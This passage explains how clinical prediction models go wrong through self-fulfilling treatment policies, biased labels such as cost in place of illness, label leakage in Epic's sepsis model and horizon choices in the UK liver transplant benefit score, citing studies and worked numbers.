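In a 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that with only two groups, the area under the curve is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, which rises from 60 of 100 to 60 of 80. Specificity is the share of patients who died who had fast-growing tumours, which rises from 60 of 100 to 80 of 120. The model's policy causes 20 extra deaths, yet its measured accuracy rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have spared 100 people the side effects without causing extra deaths, but measured accuracy would not have risen.

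van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simple setting, in which one yes-or-no characteristic divides the patients and the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. If treatment harms neither group, and a hospital that treated everyone now reserves it for patients with a good prognosis, the area under the curve cannot fall. The result holds whether the model was accurate on past patients or not. In simulations, some harmful policies raised the area by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects.

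Checking calibration would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. However, calibration also worsens when a tool helps. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If staff respond with fluids and drugs and the pressure never drops, the model seems to have overestimated the risk, and the hospital might withdraw a useful tool. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a model that stays well calibrated after deployment has had no effect on outcomes, either because it did not change who received treatment or because the change made no difference.

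These cases are hypothetical and don't show how often such harm occurs, but the reasoning behind them is used in practice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite small cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores exist partly to stop physicians from overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

### Predicted risk and expected benefit

The models in the asthma and radiotherapy examples go wrong because they estimate a different quantity from the one the hospital needs. Let *X* be what the record contains about a patient, and let *Y* = 1 if the patient dies. *Y*₀ is the outcome the patient would have without the treatment, and *Y*₁ is the outcome with it. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient.

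- Risk under past care is P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the probability of death among past patients with these characteristics, given whatever treatment they received. An ordinary prediction model estimates this.
- Risk without treatment is P(*Y*₀ = 1 | *X*), the probability that such patients would die if nobody treated them.
- Benefit from treatment is P(*Y*₀ = 1 | *X*) − P(*Y*₁ = 1 | *X*), the amount by which treatment lowers the probability of death.

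The invented numbers from the two examples, expressed as deaths, show how much these quantities can differ. For simplicity, the asthma row assumes that patients in intensive care and ordinary care were equally ill initially.

| Patients and treatment | Risk under past care | Risk without treatment | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and pneumonia, intensive care | 7% | 25% | 20 points |
| Slow-growing tumour, radiotherapy | 40% | 40% | None |
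| Fast-growing tumour, radiotherapy | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

Risk under past care is the right quantity for planning beds or setting insurance premiums, as long as care stays the same. Caruana (2022) makes this point about the pneumonia model, which he considers good for a health insurer but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A physician deciding whether a patient can safely go home needs the risk without hospital treatment. A patient considering refusing an operation likewise needs the risk without it.

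The choice of whether to start a treatment depends on how its benefit compares with its side effects and cost. A patient's risk is sometimes an adequate substitute for the benefit. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk, it lowers a 40% risk by 10 points and a 4% risk by 1 point, so the patients at highest risk gain the most. But a high risk of death can also mean that treatment is futile. Balcarcel and colleagues describe two patients with equally poor prognoses. The oxygen machine may not help the first, who has end-stage heart failure and cannot have a transplant, but it might help the second, who has received a transplant.

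### What developers can do, and what it costs

Clinicians can review what a model has learned if they can read the model. Caruana and colleagues could remove the asthma effect or redraw its graph so that asthma raised the score. Deleting asthma from the data would be less reliable, since the model might recover the pattern from related items such as wheezing. Review takes specialists' time, and they are likely to notice only patterns that surprise them. They must also guess the correction. Setting the asthma effect to zero treats these patients as average, although their risk without hospital care is much higher, and Caruana noted in his 2017 slides that collecting the correct data would be unethical. Image models are harder to review. The network that Zech and colleagues used had almost seven million adjustable numbers, and heat maps of which parts of an image influenced it are inexact.

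To counter shortcuts, developers can balance disease rates across hospitals and test the model on hospitals it has never seen. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, balancing made a model's performance at the hospitals it trained on a fair guide to its performance in Indiana. But the model trained on all the unbalanced data scored higher in Indiana, at 0.815 against 0.732 for the balanced one, probably because it had far more images to learn from. Balancing is therefore more useful for estimating accuracy realistically than for improving the model.

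A more ambitious approach is to estimate the quantity needed for the decision. Developers first write down a causal estimand, a precise definition of that quantity that names the treatment, such as "the chance of death within 30 days if we send this patient home today". They then have to make treated and untreated patients comparable, for example by weighting. If 80 of 100 similar patients received a treatment, each of the 20 untreated patients counts five times, so that together they represent all 100.

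Weighting works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This assumption can easily fail. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study, for example, physicians had electrocardiograms that the main model lacked. Weighting also requires some untreated patients. If every asthma patient had gone to intensive care, no calculation could recover what their risk would have been without it. Large randomised trials avoid the first problem, but few record enough detail about patients to show who benefits most.

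*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests limiting self-fulfilling predictions by giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Developers could also train models on data from patients whom physicians treated despite a poor prognosis. Both methods leave less data for training, and the patients whom physicians chose to treat may have been healthier than those they didn't treat in ways nobody recorded.

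Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best test of a deployed model. Researchers randomly choose which wards, hospitals or clinicians receive the model, then compare patients' outcomes between the two groups. This measures the effect of the whole system, including what physicians do with the predictions. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the treatment may have changed. A trial is still needed even if patients are weighted correctly in the training data, because physicians may ignore or misread a good estimate.

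Hospitals that can't run a trial can still monitor more than accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the FDA and its European counterpart on monitoring AI after deployment focused on predictive performance. They suggest also tracking who receives treatment and how patients in each group fare, although other changes at the hospital can make a before-and-after comparison misleading. In the radiotherapy example, this tracking would have shown that patients with fast-growing tumours were no longer given radiotherapy and that their deaths rose from 60 to 80 in every 100.

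## Predicting cost or predicting illness

A model can predict its label accurately, from well-chosen patients and sound records, and will still rank some patients too low if the label understates their needs. This is called label choice bias. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide to auditing algorithms, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call it the most common mechanism of bias they had met in their work with health providers, insurers and other organisations. The best-known case is a US algorithm that ranked patients by expected medical costs to find those who most needed help.

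### An algorithm for allocating extra care

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose candidates. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of these tools at a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using records from 2013 to 2015. All the patients had either commercial insurance or Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people.

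The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care physicians, who received information about each patient and were prompted to consider enrolling them.

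### Equal costs, unequal illness

The researchers tested whether the score was calibrated for both groups. Let *R* be the score and *Y* an outcome in the year that the score is meant to predict. The score passes if, for every value *r*,

E[*Y* | *R* = *r*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R* = *r*, White].

Black and White patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. Whether they did depended on which outcome the researchers used for *Y*.

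| Outcome, at the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score approximately passed the test for cost but failed it for illness. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more diagnosed chronic conditions than White patients. Clinical measurements also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

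Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. The gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests they received care later in the course of an illness.

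As a simplified example, suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of care per year for patients who can easily see a doctor and $2,000 for patients who can't. A model that predicts costs perfectly and selects patients whose predicted costs reach $10,000 will select people in the first group once they have four conditions, but people in the second group only once they have five.

Lack of insurance cannot explain the spending gap in this study. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, inflexible jobs, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by physicians. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black physician accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White physician. Their own data don't show how much each cause contributes, but the cost label would produce the same error whichever cause mattered most.

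To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is more a measure of the disparity than a forecast of what a better model would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a model would have to predict.

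### The experiment on labels

The researchers then trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. The first predicted total cost, and the second predicted avoidable cost, which covers emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. The middle columns give these patients' share of each total for all test patients.

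| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The largest gap in any of the three middle columns is 4.4 percentage points, so Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as similar. The gaps are larger in relative terms, since the patients the total-cost model selected had about 29% fewer active conditions than those the illness model selected. The label had its greatest effect on the racial makeup of the highest-risk group, whose Black share nearly doubled when the model predicted illness instead of total cost.

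This comparison is the researchers' test for label choice bias. If *R* and *R*′ are scores from models trained on two different labels, and the threshold *t* selects a group of similar size under each, the test asks whether

P(Black | *R* > *t*) = P(Black | *R*′ > *t*).

If the two sides of the equation differ, the choice of label changes how much help each group receives. Developers can't tell from the equation which label is better, so they must first decide what the programme is for.

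### The case for cost, and the trouble with counting illnesses

Cost has advantages as a label. Insurers record it for every patient in the same unit, and sicker people usually cost more. Care-management programmes also exist partly to save money, so it's reasonable to look for patients who will be expensive. Hospitals bought such software to handle contracts under which they bore some of the financial risk of their patients' care, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The manufacturer was also following normal practice. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

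Saving money is a weaker reason to predict total cost than it seems. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration that would put a patient in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who needs an expensive planned operation will have high costs that a care-management nurse can't prevent. A health system that wants to save money should therefore predict avoidable cost rather than total cost. Changing only the label in this way raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

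Counts of chronic conditions have a selective labels problem because a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) classifies a documented diagnosis as a proxy for disease, just as cost is a proxy for need. In the care-management study, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year than White patients (4.31 against 4.94), so they may have had fewer chances to be diagnosed.

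If physicians missed more illness in Black patients, the true difference in health at a given score was larger than 26%, so this objection doesn't justify using cost as the label. But a model trained on diagnoses could then still rank Black patients too low. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings depend less on a physician's judgement, though they exist only for patients who had the test. Developers could also use patients' own reports, for example of pain, as a label. A simple count of conditions treats mild high blood pressure and heart failure as equal. Neither illness nor cost measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme.

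### What physicians' discretion added

Physicians made the final decision about most patients. They could enrol people whom the algorithm had ranked too low, if those people were above the 55th percentile, and could decline to enrol others. About 1.3% of the sample joined the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues compared these patients with those whom simpler rules would have chosen for the same number of places. Two of the rules enrolled the same number of patients at each percentile of the score as the programme had.

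| How patients were chosen | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random within each percentile | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health within each percentile | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

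The researchers conclude that physicians corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias, but even that may overstate their effect. The difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83), and the patients who enrolled had no more chronic conditions than randomly selected patients with the same scores. The third row shows that the records contained enough information to find much sicker patients without changing how many enrolled at each score.

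The comparison doesn't isolate the physicians' judgement, because enrolment also depended on a patient's clinic, insurance history and place of residence. Physicians may also have considered factors missing from the data, such as whether a patient wanted to take part. Still, the comparison gives reason not to rely on human review to correct for a badly chosen label. A physician who sees one patient at a time can't easily notice that Black patients with a given score are, on average, sicker than White patients with the same score.

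### The manufacturer's response and what followed

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients in this dataset had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then retrained the model with the same inputs but a new label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to include such improvements in a future version of the product, but the experiment does not show that hospitals received the corrected model.

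The study did not name the product, but the Star Tribune identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was correct, but the hospital was using predicted cost to decide who needed care. Two US senators, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker, also demanded answers from federal agencies and five large health companies, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's office.

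In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use more than four years later. He said that poor and rural patients face the same disadvantage wherever they receive less care than they need. He also said that many developers describe predicted costs as "health risks" or "health needs", and proposed that public insurance programmes should not pay for tools described this way. Obermeyer has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded a company that evaluates algorithms, though its evaluations are free.

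Outsiders can't easily tell how many health systems still rank patients by predicted cost in 2026, because most of these products are proprietary and a score labelled "risk" could forecast either illness or spending. Researchers still treat the problem as current. Adebamowo and colleagues list using cost as a stand-in for need among their main examples of failures that ethics committees and journal editors should look for before approving research.

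### Why more predictors can make a model worse

Developers often give a model all the available data, expecting anything useless to have little effect. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can make a risk score worse when the label is a biased proxy. If cost is used as a proxy for medical need, an extra predictor may improve the prediction of cost but make the score a worse guide to need.

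Suppose patients with a certain set of diagnoses cost $6,000 a year on average. The half who live near a clinic cost $8,000, and the half who live far away cost $4,000. Both halves are equally ill and ought to receive $6,000 of care. A model that knows only the diagnoses predicts $6,000 for everyone, which happens to match their need. If the developers add distance to the clinic, the model predicts cost more accurately, but its scores are $2,000 above need for patients who live near the clinic and $2,000 below need for those who live far away.

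The general result compares the two models' errors. Let *N* be a patient's need, *X* the original predictors and *Z* the extra one. Let Ĉ be the cost that the larger model predicts from *X* and *Z*. Adding *Z* changes the mean squared error, measured against need, by

E[Var(Ĉ | *X*)] − 2 E[Cov(Ĉ, *N* | *X*)].

The first term measures how much *Z* changes the predictions for patients who otherwise look the same, and it is never negative. The second measures how closely those changes follow differences in need. *Z* helps only if the second term outweighs the first. In the example, distance would improve the model only if patients near the clinic needed over $2,000 more care than those far away, more than half the difference in spending.

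The harm is certain when the extra predictor is related to cost and need in opposite directions. For instance, if two patients each cost $5,000 last year and one lives far from any clinic, that patient was probably sicker, since people with a long journey tend to seek care only when they feel worse. But distance will probably keep next year's costs down too, so a cost model that includes distance will give the sicker patient the lower score.

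Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset that the care-management researchers had released, which imitates the original records without revealing anyone's identity. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and the other with 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year, and it also selected more Black patients.

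The result is useful for developers who have no better label than cost, but it does not mean that shorter lists of predictors are generally better. If the label differs from the target only by random error, extra information usually helps. Developers need some evidence about the target to know which situation applies. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the target in a small sample of patients, or testing how the choice of predictors changes under a range of plausible assumptions.

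### Comparing labels before training

Ordinary accuracy tests can't reveal a badly chosen label because they compare the model's predictions with that same label. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* therefore has people start by identifying which variable the algorithm predicts and which decision the prediction will inform. The variable can be hard to identify. In one of the guide's examples, a hospital team knows only that its software predicts "risk", and an auditor has to read the vendor's promotional material to learn that this means next year's costs.

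*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) puts a similar question first among 11 that developers or hospitals can ask before using a model. The paper applies the checklist to four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The label raised concerns in all four because readmission measures the use of hospital care, so a seriously ill patient who cannot get to a hospital, or doesn't want to go, is counted as a success.

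*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a more technical method for comparing candidate labels using a small sample. For each label, AEquity trains separate autoencoders on the Black and White patients classed as high-risk. An autoencoder is a program that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it. AEquity measures how quickly the reconstruction error falls as the program is trained on more records, and converts this into a number that is higher for groups that are harder to learn. A large difference between the two groups' numbers suggests that the label selects different kinds of patients from each group, so developers should prefer the label with the smallest difference.

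Gulamali and colleagues tested the method on the care-management problem with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. With total cost as the label, the numbers for high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). With active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. AEquity thus pointed to the same label as the original study, using far fewer records. Among low-risk patients, the groups differed under every label, but least under chronic conditions.

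The test was fairly easy because the researchers already knew which label was supposed to perform better. AEquity also measures whether the selected patients resemble each other, not whether they are the patients most in need. A label that missed depression equally often in both groups could pass, while a good label could fail if a disease takes different forms in the two groups. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot identify what causes a difference and that developers still need to find a reliable standard for the outcome. AEquity is therefore best suited to screening a list of labels that clinicians already consider reasonable.

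## Outcomes taken from clinicians' judgements, and the time over which they are measured

A model trained on experts' diagnoses also learns their oversights, although a diagnosis seems a safer label than a bill because the expert has looked at the patient or the scan. Developers must also decide when an outcome counts as having happened and how many years to follow each patient. These decisions can change which patients a tool favours as much as the choice between cost and illness as the label does.

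### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

Osteoarthritis gradually damages the joints. Radiologists grade its severity in the knee from X-rays, usually on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago from research on white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make their pain worse, or the grade may miss damage inside the knee.

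In 2021 a US research team published a test of these explanations that changed the label. It used X-rays and questionnaire answers from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The questionnaire gives each knee a pain score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. The team trained a neural network on 2,877 of these people to predict the pain score from the X-ray, and tested it on the other 1,295. Pain was the main label, but the network also had to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded, which steered it towards medically meaningful parts of the image.

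The team then measured how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity could explain. It fitted the equation

pain score = *a* + *b* × (patient is Black) + *c* × severity,

in which *b* is the difference in pain between Black patients and others whose knees look equally damaged. If *b* shrinks when severity enters the equation, the damage visible on the X-ray accounts for part of the gap.

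| Severity measure in the equation | Remaining gap (points) | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 | 43% |

The network's score also explained more of the gap than the grade did, both between income groups (32% against 16%) and between education groups (30% against 8%).

The network's score still predicted pain almost as strongly after the team adjusted for race, income and education, which suggests that the network was not just recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. The score also beat the grade at recruitment sites that the team had left out of training, although it explained only 31% of the racial gap at those sites on average.

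To find out whether the label or the choice of patients mattered more, the team retrained the network without any Black patients. It compared the result with networks trained on five sets of the same size, from which it had removed other patients at random. The network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while the other five averaged 4.9 times. Changing the label therefore helped even when the training data included no Black patients, but about half of the reduction depended on including them.

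The choice of label could affect who gets a knee replacement, because patients with higher grades are more likely to receive one. The team simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible for surgery if the pain is severe and the X-ray shows severe disease. Under this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified with the radiologists' grade and 22% with the network's score. The simulation kept the total number of "severe" knees the same, so every knee that the score moved into this category displaced one that radiologists had put there. Nobody knows whether patients would be better off as a result. The team did not observe surgeons' decisions, and no trial had shown that the benefit of a knee replacement depends on how the X-ray looks.

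The network's score also predicts an individual's pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the standard grade, and physicians can ask patients how much a knee hurts. The finding is more useful as evidence that the grade omits something visible on the X-ray. The team could not identify what that was, which makes it hard for radiologists to improve the scale.

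### When a pathologist's diagnosis defines cancer

Developers of cancer software usually use a pathologist's diagnosis as the label, because patients can't report whether a cell is cancerous the way they can report pain. The borderline bone marrow cells that Gitau describes can determine whether a patient is diagnosed with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells, because the World Health Organization's 2022 criteria require plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow.

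Suppose a sample contains 500 cells. Five pathologists agree that 45 of them are plasma cells, and three of the pathologists count another 10. A majority vote gives 55 plasma cells, or 11%, which is above the threshold. If one of the two stricter pathologists had labelled the sample alone, the figure would be 9%. The model would learn a different standard in each case, and its developers could report high accuracy in both.

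Gitau recommends keeping the disagreement in the data by using soft labels, which record how likely each answer is instead of a single verdict. Each of the 10 disputed cells would then count as 0.6 of a plasma cell, for a total of 51, or 10.2%. A model trained this way can learn that the patient is close to the threshold. However, several experts must examine every case, and the labels still reflect what those experts were taught.

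Even when pathologists agree that a tumour is cancer, they can't tell whether it needs treatment. Some tumours grow so slowly that the patient would die of something else first. Detecting a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death is called overdiagnosis. Patients need to know whether a cancer would harm them if left untreated, and the pathologist's diagnosis is a proxy for that.

Suppose pathologists would diagnose melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in 100 of 1,000 skin lesions, and 60 of those would eventually spread if untreated. Software that flags exactly those 100 lesions matches the pathologists' diagnoses perfectly, yet 40 people have surgery and live with a cancer diagnosis for no benefit. Cheap software could increase that number by making it practical to examine many more healthy people. Extra screening is especially likely to find slow-growing tumours because they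 stay detectable for longer than fast-growing ones.

Developers could instead use a label such as whether the cancer later spread or killed the patient. This would take years of follow-up, and treatment would hide the risk, as it did for the asthma patients. Surgeons remove most of the lesions that pathologists call cancer, so nobody learns which ones would have been harmless. Some patients with low-risk tumours, particularly of the prostate, choose regular monitoring over an operation, and their records show how untreated tumours behave. But physicians offer monitoring to patients whose tumours already look safe, so a model trained on their records could underestimate the danger to other patients. Using spread as the label would spare some patients unnecessary surgery but could leave a few dangerous cancers untreated.

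### Which patients count as having sepsis

Sepsis has no single decisive test, so developers can choose among several definitions. Epic at first evaluated its sepsis model with billing codes. These codes are easy to collect, but they reflect what staff documented for payment, and a code alone doesn't show the hour sepsis began. A high score that appeared only after the patient was plainly septic can then be counted as a correct prediction.

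In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital system tested the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model against clinical criteria. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an area under the curve of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. Epic's information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he called a definition based only on billing codes imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

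Clinical criteria vary too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Boston-based Mass General Brigham system, without showing the scores to clinicians. They evaluated the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research, was also used to train the model. SEP-1 comes from the federal programme that measures hospitals' quality of care. The Adult Sepsis Event is a public-health definition that requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

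| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The number of septic patients more than doubles between the strictest and the broadest definition. An alert for a patient who meets only Sepsis-3 is correct under that definition but false under SEP-1. The model did better on SEP-1 than on the definition it was trained to predict. The timing may partly explain this, since a later onset gives the software more measurements before the test ends.

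The mix of patients also affects measured accuracy. In about two-thirds of the visits in this study, the patient went home from the emergency department, and most of these patients are easy to distinguish from someone with sepsis. When only admitted patients were counted, the area under the curve for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that plans to use the tool on its wards.

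### Software that detects the physician's suspicion

A sepsis model can perform well in tests by detecting signs that a physician already suspects sepsis. Suppose a physician examines a feverish patient at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, and at 10:20 the patient's score rises above the threshold. At 11:00 a blood result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard test records a correct prediction 40 minutes before onset, but the prediction gave the physician no new information. This is a form of label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain information about the label that won't be useful, or won't exist, when someone needs the prediction.

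Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on the first version of Epic's model. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is) before the patient met the formal criteria. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

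| Predictions included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance. Excluding only the predictions made after a blood culture order reduced the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, the largest drop for any of the four orders. Doing the same for fluids reduced it only to 0.61. Physicians usually order a culture when they strongly suspect an infection, so this pattern fits the leakage explanation.

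Part of the decline occurs because the record contains little data early in a hospital stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To separate this effect from reliance on clinicians' actions, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar data. Its area under the curve also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 on the same comparison, so missing data probably explain much of its decline and reliance on clinicians' actions the rest. Whatever the cause, Epic's model gave little help before treatment began, when an alert would have been most valuable.

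In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the same model in clinical practice had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Dutta and colleagues discuss one before-and-after study of the first version, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts. But that study used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis. If the alerts made staff more attentive to sepsis, staff may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among patients coded as having sepsis even if the alerts saved no lives.

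Wong and colleagues found that the second version had an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the second version still achieved 0.80 to 0.90. For patients it identified correctly, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. This is much stronger evidence of useful warning than any for the first version, though the researchers did not measure whether patients fared better.

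Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of performance before treatment, but their test is weak under Sepsis-3 because they set the onset at the first culture or antibiotic, so excluding predictions made after those orders removes almost nothing. Only SEP-1 sets the onset without reference to treatment, and there the area under the curve fell slightly. Lactate orders are a better test for Sepsis-3. When the researchers excluded predictions made after the first lactate order, the area fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure of accuracy rose in the same analysis, which suggests that the mix of patients had also changed, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

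A label that depends on clinicians' orders can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Clinicians saw the alerts in the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied. If an alert led a physician to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs were failing for another reason, the patient would then meet the definition of sepsis, and the false alarm could be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

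### Five years of life after a liver transplant

Donated livers are scarce, so offering one to a patient means withholding it from someone else. Before 2018, the UK offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its patients by how urgently they needed a transplant. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with a national ranking that uses a Transplant Benefit Score for most patients.

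In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the two statistical models behind the benefit score, one predicting how long a patient will survive on the waiting list and the other predicting survival after a transplant. They simulated the scheme using each model alone and both combined. Ranking by survival on the list favours the patients closest to death, including some who would not live long with a new liver, while ranking by survival after the operation favours the fittest, who may be able to wait. The benefit score uses the difference between the two predictions, which is meant to estimate how much survival a patient would gain from a transplant, a quantity that an ordinary risk score leaves out.

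The difference also depends on how far ahead the models look. Let *S*₁(*t*) be the probability that a patient is alive after *t* years with a transplant, and *S*₀(*t*) the probability without one. The expected gain within a horizon of *H* years is

*B*(*H*) = ∫₀ᴴ [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)] d*t*,

the area between the two survival curves up to year *H*. The UK score uses a horizon of five years, so no patient can gain more than five years, however long they might live.

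In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live for an average of 4 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 60-year-old would live for an average of 1.5 years without a transplant and 12 years with one. If each patient's yearly risk of death stays constant, which is a simplification, the expected gains are as follows.

| Horizon | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 60-year-old |
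|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 years | 4.8 years | 5.3 years |
| 20 years | 10.6 years | 8.2 years |
| No limit | 26.0 years | 10.5 years |

With a five-year horizon, the older patient ranks first because the younger one would probably survive much of that period without a transplant, and the decades afterwards don't count. The 30-year-old's score would rise as the disease got worse, so the ranking doesn't permanently exclude younger patients, but they may have to become sicker before they receive an offer.

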